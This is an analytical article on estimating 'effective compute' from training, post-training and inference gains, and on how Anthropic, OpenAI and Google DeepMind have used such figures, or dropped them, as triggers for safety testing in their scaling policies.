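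Using the small model with the verifier instead of the 175-billion-parameter model saves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, but each 200-token answer takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ more FLOP. After roughly 650 million answers, the extra inference has used up the saving. A service with a million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that number in about two months, so it would do better to train the large model. The small model with the verifier is the better choice for someone with only a few thousand problems to solve.

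This gives companies with many customers a reason to spend more on training instead, so that each answer is cheaper. They can train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that using about 16 times as much training compute can cut inference compute to a fifth without reducing performance. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the ratio of models' actual size to their recommended size has been falling by about 42% a year. The public may therefore mainly see the cheapest form of a model, while its developer or a few wealthy customers pay for longer inference and get better results from the same parameters.

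The gap between the two can close as prices fall. Epoch AI argues that high inference costs may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance drops quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that, for one broad index of benchmarks, this cost falls by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, performance that costs 200 times too much for general use would become affordable in about 15 months. The estimate depends heavily on the method and the models included, however. A weighted average of the same data gave a factor of 32,000 a year, which dropped to 27 when one group of models was left out.

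A high cost per answer also matters less when the answer replaces a lot of work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons inference costs may be rising. Models may be taking on larger tasks, or they may be spending more on compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. A $10 attempt is far too expensive for a question that a search engine could answer, but a company could pay for dozens of failed attempts at a security test that would take an expert a full day and still save money.

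## Combining multipliers into a figure for effective compute

A finished model combines many gains. Its developers pre-train it with better methods than they had a few years earlier, fine-tune it, apply reinforcement learning, and run it in a scaffold with a generous token budget. To express all of this as one figure, a developer could extend the earlier formula:

effective compute = pre-training compute × pre-training efficiency × post-training gain

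Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of a baseline year, and then adds reasoning training with a CEG of 10. The effective compute is 10²⁵ × 3 × 10 = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers can easily count the gain from post-training compute twice. If the reasoning training took another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the physical total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, but the developer should still multiply 10²⁵ by the CEG, because the CEG already includes whatever those extra operations achieved. A comparison with an older model should also account for that model's post-training. If last year's model took the same pre-training compute, used the baseline methods and had post-training with a CEG of 4, the new model has 7.5 times its effective compute, not 30 times.

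### When multiplying works

With the log-linear formula, multiplying two CEGs is the same as adding the points that the two techniques gain:

CEG₁ × CEG₂ = 10^(Δ₁/b) × 10^(Δ₂/b) = 10^((Δ₁ + Δ₂)/b)

Multiplying the techniques' compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) gives the right combined figure only if the techniques add as many points together as they do separately. They often add fewer, because they correct some of the same mistakes. Suppose a calculator and a verifier each add 10 points to a mathematics score, and each tenfold increase in training compute also adds 10. Each technique then has a CEG of 10, so the product is 100. If 8 of each technique's 10 points come from correcting the same arithmetic errors, the two together add only 12 points, and the combined CEG is about 16. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among training methods.

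The gains from two scaffolds can overlap or multiply. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos collected results on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. By their reading, Reflexion added 29 points to GPT-3.5's score (a CEG of about 86) and LATS added 39 (about 400). Both let the model learn from its failed attempts, so multiplying their CEGs to get 34,000 would count much of the same benefit twice. ReACT, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, added 9 points, for a CEG of 4. They expected LATS to make ReACT redundant, but the two together added 49 points, one more than the sum of their separate gains. Their combined CEG was about 1,800, slightly above the 1,600 obtained by multiplying their separate CEGs. They weren't sure they had interpreted the published scores correctly, and results from one benchmark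 are weak evidence about other combinations.

A technique's CEG can also vary greatly between models and tasks, and the results for majority voting vary too much to choose a single number. Lifland and colleagues calculate that voting alone gave a CEG of between 1.4 and 2 on five benchmarks of mathematics and common sense. When Google added voting to the smallest Minerva model, the CEG rose by a factor of about 700 on MATH but only 1.2 on GSM8k.

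Multiplying factors from different tasks makes even less sense. InstructGPT's 3,900 for human preference times the verifier's 26 for school mathematics is about 100,000, but no one would expect that gain on any task. The factors also depend on scale, so a developer can't safely apply a factor measured on a small model to a large one. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much their enhancements could improve a model together.

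### AlphaCode's six additions

It is safer to measure the combined gain directly, as DeepMind's results for AlphaCode allow. This 2022 system for programming contests writes many candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem, and submits up to ten of the rest. Its developers started with a plain fine-tuned model and made six additions, one on top of another:

- a second training task, in which the model fills in missing pieces of text
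- tempering, which rescales the model's probabilities during training
- labels giving each problem's topic and difficulty
- training on wrong programs as well as right ones, with a label for each, so that the developers can ask for a right one
- GOLD, a training method that concentrates on solutions the model already finds likely, since it needs only one that works
- clustering, which runs the candidates on new inputs, groups those that behave alike, and submits one from each large group

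Together, the additions raised the share of problems a 1-billion-parameter model solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. Most of the gain came from GOLD and from labeling programs as right or wrong, while some of the other steps added nothing. Because each result includes all the earlier additions, a different order could have changed how much of the gain was credited to each one, but not the total.

A model with 300 million parameters and all six additions beat the plain model with 1 billion parameters, which had also been trained on more text. Davidson and colleagues estimated the combined CEG at about 6. The additions took about 0.45% of pre-training compute and less than doubled the compute used for inference. Multiplying six separately estimated CEGs would have overstated the combined gain if the additions' effects overlapped.

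Generating more candidates brought a larger gain. With 1,000 times as many candidates, the 300-million-parameter model beat a 9-billion-parameter model. Each candidate from the small model takes about a thirtieth of the compute, so the small model used roughly 33 times as much inference compute as the large one. Multiplying this gain by the factor of 6 from the additions would be risky, because the value of an addition can depend on the number of candidates. Clustering is more useful when there are more candidates to sort, but a change that makes a single program more likely to work may matter less when the model can write a million of them.

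### SaferAI's forecast

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues collected their CEGs for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, to forecast how quickly post-training gains accumulate. If someone steals a model or its developer releases the parameters, other people can keep improving it for years, so a risk assessment needs a rough estimate of the total gain.

The forecast starts with CEGs for about twenty techniques, mostly from the survey by Davidson and colleagues. Lifland and colleagues adjusted these by hand to represent an "average task". For example, they thought a web browser gave a CEG of about 20 for answering questions. Since it seemed to help with roughly two of their five kinds of task, they multiplied 20 by 2/5 and got 8. This counts the other three kinds as 0, but a technique that does nothing has a CEG of 1. A geometric mean, which suits ratios better,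 would be 20^(2/5), or about 3.3, so 8 is probably too high.

Next, they guessed how well each technique combines with earlier ones of the same type. The guess is an exponent between 0 (no further gain) and 1 (full multiplication). In their table, few-shot prompting has a CEG of 26. Chain-of-thought prompting has a CEG of 3 and an exponent of 0.5, so the total for prompting is 26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45. The other totals are 16 for tools, 44 for scaffolds, 161 for ways of choosing among answers, and 169 for fine-tuning data.

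Finally, they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and combined them with a constant, M:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The largest total counts in full and each later one counts for less. They chose M = 0.6, partly by intuition, and calculated the total at successive dates to find a trend. Putting the five final totals into the formula shows how much depends on that choice:

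| M | Total CEG from the five final totals | Their estimated growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 4× |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 6× |
| 0.6 | 46,000 | 10× |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 40× |

Full multiplication (M = 1) would give about 860 million. One of the inputs also appears to be a mistake. The total for fine-tuning data rises from 30 to 134 when a technique with an exponent of 0 is applied, which should have left the total unchanged. Correcting this lowers the total at M = 0.6 to about 19,000.

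By Lifland and colleagues' own reasoning, even this seems too high for some tasks. They think it practically impossible for post-training to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit the CEG from post-training on that task to less than 10,000, but their method doesn't apply such a limit. It also includes a verifier that multiplies inference compute by 200 and a scaffold that multiplies it by about 160, although they had set a limit of 100.

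They ask readers not to take the tenfold annual growth too seriously. Newer techniques often use more inference compute, which inflates the trend, while leaving out techniques without a measurable CEG lowers it. They guess that these errors roughly cancel out. Returns could also diminish as people run out of ways to improve one base model, which is hard to see when researchers keep moving to new models. They mainly recommend testing combinations of techniques on fixed base models and, for most purposes, forecasting performance directly instead of converting it to compute.

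### A single scale for many benchmarks

Another approach avoids separate multipliers altogether. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places finished models on one scale of capability and asks how much training compute each position normally requires. It assumes that a model m with capability C_m gets this score on a benchmark b:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

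D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all the values at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the scale can compare models that were never scored on the same benchmark.

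To give the scale a fixed point and a unit, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

To separate better methods from more compute, the researchers use a second equation, where F is a model's training compute:

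C_m = k × ln F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the model's methods, and k for the effect of extra compute with the same methods. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained in a consistent way at several sizes, give an average k of 0.168. Among the models that set new records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Estimates of this factor range from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs between the families. Using k from LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20.

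These figures include post-training gains without separating them, because the scores come from finished models, including reasoning models at high effort. If reinforcement learning makes a model much better for little extra training compute, nearly all of the improvement is counted in b. Gains from longer inference are also counted in b, since F includes only training compute. When the researchers estimate progress, they leave out models trained on a larger model's answers, because F would not include the compute used for the larger model. The scale also doesn't reflect gains from scaffolds built after the tests.

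The same equation gives a rough post-training multiplier for one pair of models. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on this scale and o1 scores 2.28. If o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training added, the gain of 0.51 units is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21. Using the highest and lowest values of k gives 13 and 70. The estimate of 21 roughly agrees with Epoch AI's central estimate of about 10 for reasoning training, but both are uncertain, and the estimate of 21 relies on a value of k from another company's models.

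A single number also hides narrow gains because it averages across skills. Claude models did better than the fitted formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer that concentrates its post-training on programming could improve one dangerous skill much more than it raises the overall figure.

### Estimates of yearly progress

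The sixfold figure is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 3× a year, equivalent to a halving time of eight months. That estimate is based on how well pre-trained models predict text, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, tools and reasoning. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated catch-up progress at 16× to 60× a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that later developers need to match a level of capability that an earlier model reached.

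For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the usual guess for GPT-4, these rates imply very different requirements a year later:

| What the estimate compares | Fall in compute per year | Compute needed after one year | Includes post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction (Epoch AI) | 3× | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Models with record capability (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 6× (1× to 50×) | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
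| Models with record quality of methods (same paper) | 9× (3× to 40×) | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| Later models matching an earlier one (MIRI researcher) | 16× to 60× | 3 × 10²³ to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |

Catching up is easier than leading because later developers know the result is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers. Their models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, and their training data may contain benchmark questions or material designed to raise benchmark scores. Part of the 16× to 60× figure may therefore reflect better preparation for the tests. The 3× figure is probably too low as a measure of catch-up because it leaves out post-training and learning from larger models.

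The sixfold estimate best matches effective compute at the frontier, although its range is too wide for a precise calculation. Lifland's best guess, in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, was about 6.3× a year, with software accounting for 55% of progress. In the same post, Lifland also reports an informal estimate of about 50% from Anson Ho, the first author of both Epoch AI's text-prediction study and *A Rosetta Stone*. Epoch AI's published figure was 35%, and as Lifland understood it, Ho's estimate was higher mainly because of post-training. These estimates come from a small group of people who share data and discuss each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

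A company that multiplied the 6× figure for yearly progress by 10× for reasoning training would count part of the reasoning gain twice, because the 6× already includes some post-training gains. Only the 3× figure excludes post-training, so only that figure can be multiplied by a separate post-training multiplier.

### OpenAI's perplexity data

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of its progress in pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. His figures are for log-perplexity, which is the loss in a scaling law. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal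 pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are, the probability a model typically assigned to the correct token rose from 40% at GPT-4's score to 47% at 0.76.

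These figures can't support a full series for effective compute. Even for pre-training alone, converting a loss into compute requires a scaling law, with its floor E and exponent α, for one fixed training method on this code. Mint's *Explained* reports that OpenAI doesn't know the floor, which matters a great deal. Going from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 multiplies effective compute by ((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/α), which gives these values:

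| Assumed floor, E | Gain if α = 0.1 | Gain if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6× | 37× |
| 0.3 | 17× | 280× |
| 0.5 | 95× | 9,000× |
| 0.6 | 750× | 560,000× |

OpenAI could narrow this range by training a series of small models with one fixed method and fitting the curve on the same code. Splitting the result into physical compute and better methods would also require the FLOP for each model, because the loss alone can't separate the two. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* mentions a footnote in which OpenAI attributes a steep acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in both research and compute.

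Losses are also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. If a new tokenizer packs 10% more text into each token, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 10% higher loss per token. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens would solve the problem, and Microsoft has suggested doing so for comparisons between companies.

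The measure can compare two models without a fitted curve. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, using the same tokenizer, and Microsoft describes this as in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. On this text, the two models therefore have about the same effective compute from pre-training, regardless of how much compute each company used.

The measure captures almost none of the effect of post-training. Mint lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, because step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi points out, perplexity on the graph changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An effective-compute series based on perplexity would therefore show OpenAI's models barely improving throughout the rise of reasoning models.

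Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity series leaves out. He used open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the pooled scale described above. Among models whose base models had equal perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or mixed text. A series based on perplexity would therefore miss about half of recent progress in these models. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share holds for closed models like OpenAI's. A developer that had to stop at a fixed perplexity would also have reason to put more effort into post-training than the developers in his data did.

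## Effective compute as a trigger for testing in company policies

Developers can't run a full set of safety tests after every change to a model, because one round of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, can take about a month. A company therefore needs a rule, called an evaluation trigger, for when a model has improved enough to need testing again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all based their first triggers on effective compute. The main advantage of effective compute is that a developer can estimate it while a model is still in training.

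The trigger only starts the tests. The policy requires stronger safeguards if the model has reached a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability.

### How the trigger works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a short preliminary check that decides whether a model needs full testing:

1. Take the last model that went through full testing as the baseline.
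2. Estimate the new model's effective compute relative to that baseline.
3. Compare the ratio with the trigger, which Anthropic set at 4×.
4. Check how long fine-tuning and similar improvements have been accumulating. Anthropic's limit was six months.
5. Run the full tests if the model has reached either limit. If it has reached neither, the policy requires no further testing, although the executive responsible for the policy can still order it.

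A company must measure the increase in effective compute from the last model it tested, not the last one it released. Suppose full tests are required at a 4× increase, and a company tests model A, then builds B with twice A's effective compute and C with twice B's. C has four times A's effective compute, so it needs the full tests. If the company compared each model only with the previous release, it would find a 2× increase each time and could keep releasing models at this pace without ever testing again.

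Suppose the baseline took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The company trains a new model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods twice as efficient. The new model's effective compute is 1.5 × 2 = 3 times the baseline's, which is below the trigger. If the new model's post-training also gives it 1.5 times the gain that the baseline got, the ratio becomes 4.5, which is above the trigger.

The company's definition of effective compute determines whether it has to test this model. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as an improvement in a *pretrained* model equivalent to multiplying the baseline's training compute by K. Under that definition, the ratio stays at 3 however good the post-training is, so only the six-month limit would require a test.

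The ratio is also an estimate. Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets from risky fields, such as coding and science. Converting a loss into a ratio requires a scaling law, as with OpenAI's perplexity figures, and the result depends heavily on that law's exponent, α. If α is 0.05, a model reaches 4× when the removable part of its loss has fallen by 6.7%. A company that believed α was 0.06 would calculate only 3.2× from the same fall and would not test. The result also depends on the weights. If a model is at 8× on code and 2× on science, a geometric mean with equal weights gives 4×, but giving code a weight of one-third lowers the result to 3.2×. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question and allowed for replacing the metric later.

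A model can also move well past the trigger during testing. Suppose a training run uses compute at a constant rate for 100 days and ends at 10 times the baseline's compute, with no change in efficiency. The model reaches the 4× trigger on day 40. If testing takes 30 days and training continues, the model is at 7× when the results arrive.

### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, required full tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first, even in the middle of a training run. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger and lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2, published two months later, kept both rules.

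Anthropic included the six-month limit to account for improvements from post-training. It explained that it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. Its footnote on the subject links to the survey by Davidson and colleagues, whose estimates vary widely between techniques and tasks.

An appendix to the same policy estimates that post-training raises effective compute by a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.7 in six months. A model just under the 4× threshold, with just under six months of post-training, could therefore be roughly 7× ahead of the last tested model without triggering new tests. If post-training gains were tenfold a year, as Lifland and colleagues forecast for SaferAI, the gap could approach 13×.

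Post-training gains also arrive unevenly. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training was a multiplier of about 10. A developer that added reasoning training to an existing base model would exceed the 4× allowance in one step, but a measure based on pre-training would not change. Until the six months ran out, the developer would test the model only if it chose to.

The appendix also puts the growth of physical compute in frontier training at 4.2× a year and the gain from better algorithms at 2.8× a year, or about 12× together. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in 6.7 months, so a company would usually have reached the 2023 policy's three-month limit first. A six-month limit would fall at nearly the same time as the fourfold increase. These figures are averages for the whole field, and a single company's models improve in larger and less regular steps.

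The time limit was what mattered in the best-documented case. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, and added in the policy's changelog that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

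The company missed a deadline by three days and then doubled the time allowed. The delay was trivial, and the reason for the extension is plausible. Still, people could notice the lapse and argue about the response because the rule set a date.

Anthropic also used effective compute to limit training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training of any other model that reached 1× the first model's effective compute until the security was ready. If tests put a model just below a threshold, the responsible executive could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. An estimate that is too low would only delay a test when effective compute is used as a trigger, but under the 1× rule it would let the company train a model it had promised not to train yet.

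### Triggers of 2×, 4× and 6×

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in late 2023, set the trigger for testing at a twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

The table shows roughly how long a developer would take to reach each trigger at the growth rates in Anthropic's appendix. The last column uses Redwood Research's rough estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by one standard deviation of human performance.

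| Trigger | Months at 12× a year (pre-training only) | Months at 35× a year (with post-training) | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 4× (Anthropic, 2023 to 2025) | 6.7 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| 6× (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 8.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

An improvement of 0.6 standard deviations would take a person from the middle of a group to about the 73rd percentile. If Redwood's estimate is even roughly right, a model could improve noticeably between tests under the 4× rule, and a developer could stop at 3.9× and release the model without full testing.

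The smallest trigger isn't necessarily the strictest, because the companies measured effective compute themselves. Suppose two companies each double their physical compute and make the same improvement in their methods. If one values the improvement at 3× and the other at 1.5×, the first calculates a 6× increase in effective compute and would have to test even under Google DeepMind's rule, while the second calculates a 3× increase and would not have to test even under Anthropic's.

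OpenAI's later policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), links testing to decisions about using a model and commits the company to testing models during development as well as before deployment. The company's reason, which applies equally to compute triggers, is that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before, so it releases better models more often. It wants automated tests that can keep up with the releases, and occasional slower, deeper studies to check that those tests are still reliable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, confirms that the company still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

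### How version 3 replaced the 4× rule

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has no 4× trigger. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes what its models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place, and why the company is continuing. If it releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. Five months later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept this arrangement with some changes.

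| Version | Size of improvement that triggers action | Time limit | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | 4× effective compute | 3 months | Full tests |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | 4× effective compute | 6 months of accumulated post-training | Full tests |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "Significantly more capable" than the models in the latest Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | Risk Report, with a published analysis of the new model in between |
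| 3.4 (July 2026) | "Significantly more capable" than all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | 3 to 6 months | Risk Report, with a published analysis of the new model in between |

Version 3.0 kept the time limit but dropped the compute ratio. Anthropic (2026) doesn't discuss the 4× rule in its announcement of that version, so its reasons for dropping the rule can only be inferred. It does describe a closely related problem, which is that it had expected its capability thresholds to give clear answers but found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being sure whether they had crossed it.

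Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A precise rule for when to start testing is less useful when even full testing can't show whether the risk is high.

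Anthropic had already begun to rely on judgement before version 3.0. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0. Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

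The new arrangement also starts later in a model's development. Under version 2.2, a model could reach the 4× threshold in the middle of pre-training and require tests before anyone used it. Under version 3.4, the reporting duties begin when Anthropic deploys a model, publicly or internally. Internal models count if they could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly greater than those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such risks are significantly greater than those of every model it has publicly analysed, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis.

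Because the baseline changed between versions 3.0 and 3.4, a series of modest improvements might never require a separate risk analysis. Suppose a Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases B, a modest improvement, with a system card (the document that accompanies a new model) that analyses its risks. Model C is another modest improvement. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would compare C with A and might find it significantly more capable, which would require a separate analysis. Under version 3.4, C needs one only if it is also significantly more capable than B. The effect is limited because B's analysis is already public and the next regular Risk Report has to cover C.

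### The case for a number and the case for judgement

A company can apply a numerical trigger before a model is finished. If it plans a training run with ten times the compute of its last tested model, it knows in advance that it will need tests and can schedule the staff. A number is also harder to reinterpret under commercial pressure. A manager who wants to release a model quickly can argue that it isn't *significantly* better, but would have to change a calculation to report 3.9× instead of 4.5×.

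Outsiders can check such a number only if the company shares its figures, and companies rarely publish even their physical training compute. An auditor with access to internal records could check more. Versions 2.2 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy both provide for a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but the review excludes what Anthropic calls "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that Anthropic had recorded a model at 4× and failed to test it. The review might not cover whether Anthropic was right to consider a model only slightly more capable, because that is closer to a question of substance.

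The case for judgement is that effective compute is a poor guide to particular dangers. A model might improve fourfold on a broad mix of code and science without getting better at the steps that people fail at when making a weapon, while a much smaller gain might remove the last obstacle. The danger also depends on what a company lets a model do. Letting a model run experiments without supervision gives it more opportunity for sabotage, even though its effective compute stays the same. Version 3.4's rule about autonomous research covers that situation, which no threshold based on a compute ratio could cover.

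A company that relies on judgement can also account for post-training immediately. If reinforcement learning substantially changes a model in a few weeks, the company can see this in its test results without waiting for a set date or converting the gain into compute.

The obvious weakness is that the company judges itself. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give their personal assessment of the new policy. They don't discuss the 4× trigger. They welcome the Risk Reports because these cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Their first reaction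 to version 3.0 was fairly negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied it.

Williams and Freund also say the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop development. The phrase "significantly more capable" creates a similar but weaker incentive, since the company only has to publish an analysis. A compute trigger is less vulnerable because the company calculates it before it has the full test results, but the company could still influence the result through its choice of datasets, weights and scaling curve.

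Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already combined the two approaches. It made tests compulsory at a 4× increase in effective compute and let the responsible executive order them earlier for any reason. Anthropic could have kept a numerical minimum and added the newer rules about deployment and autonomous research. The number would still help catch a large pre-training run early, which is the case it measures best. Removing it saves the company the work of maintaining an uncertain metric, but also removes the only rule that applied automatically during training.

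### From 9× to 81×

Effective compute still has one role in version 3.4, as a way to describe the speed of progress. Anthropic wants to recognise the point at which AI systems dramatically accelerate AI research. One sign would be a doubling of the rate of progress, and a footnote explains what this means. If developers normally increase compute by 3× a year and algorithmic efficiency by 3×, the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9× a year. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one:

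9 × 9 = 81×

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly factor because these gains multiply. After t years, the total gain is 9^t at the normal rate and 9^(2t) at double the rate. Developers would then reach the usual yearly gain of 9× in six months and 81× in a year. These figures are only illustrative. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, because progress depends on more than their work.

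Version 2.2 had a similar threshold with larger numbers. In it, Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew by an average of about 35× a year from 2018 to 2024, multiplying yearly rates of 4.2× for physical compute, 2.8× for algorithmic efficiency and 3× for post-training. Two years of that growth within a single year would be 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000×. The 2.8× comes from Epoch AI's study of text prediction, so it doesn't overlap with the post-training factor.

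However, the 3× for post-training was an informal estimate, and squaring the total also squares any error in it:

| Assumed post-training gain per year | Normal growth per year | Growth at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | 12× | 140× |
| 2× | 24× | 550× |
| 3× (Anthropic's estimate) | 35× | 1,200× |
| 5× | 59× | 3,500× |
| 10× | 118× | 14,000× |

A company that looked for a fixed figure of 1,000× could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It is safer to look for a doubling in the rate of progress. On the pooled scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a rise from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year would be a doubling however the units convert into effective compute, provided that the conversion stays the same. Later versions of the policy moved in this direction. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, and version 3.1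 clarified that this meant progress in overall capability.

Anthropic added further conditions. The new rate must be twice what the company would have expected, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly have caused much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Version 3.4 also clarifies that a model has not crossed this part of the threshold if progress stays constant only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold's second test, which doesn't use effective compute, is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

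OpenAI measures the same danger in calendar time. One sign of its Critical level for self-improvement is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's illustration, five times the normal rate for a year would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000×. Over three months it would mean about 16×, compared with 3× for three months at double the normal rate. OpenAI's sign therefore requires a much larger speedup than Anthropic's, and would appear later if progress accelerated gradually. It is also easier to explain to a board, although someone has to decide what counts as a generation.

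### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different safeguards for three stages of a model's lifecycle. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During internal deployment, it monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at a larger scale. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

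The trigger here is a decision to widen access to a model, so no one has to estimate a multiplier. It works equally well whether the model improved through a huge pre-training run or a few days of fine-tuning, since either way the model needs a review before employees or customers can use it.

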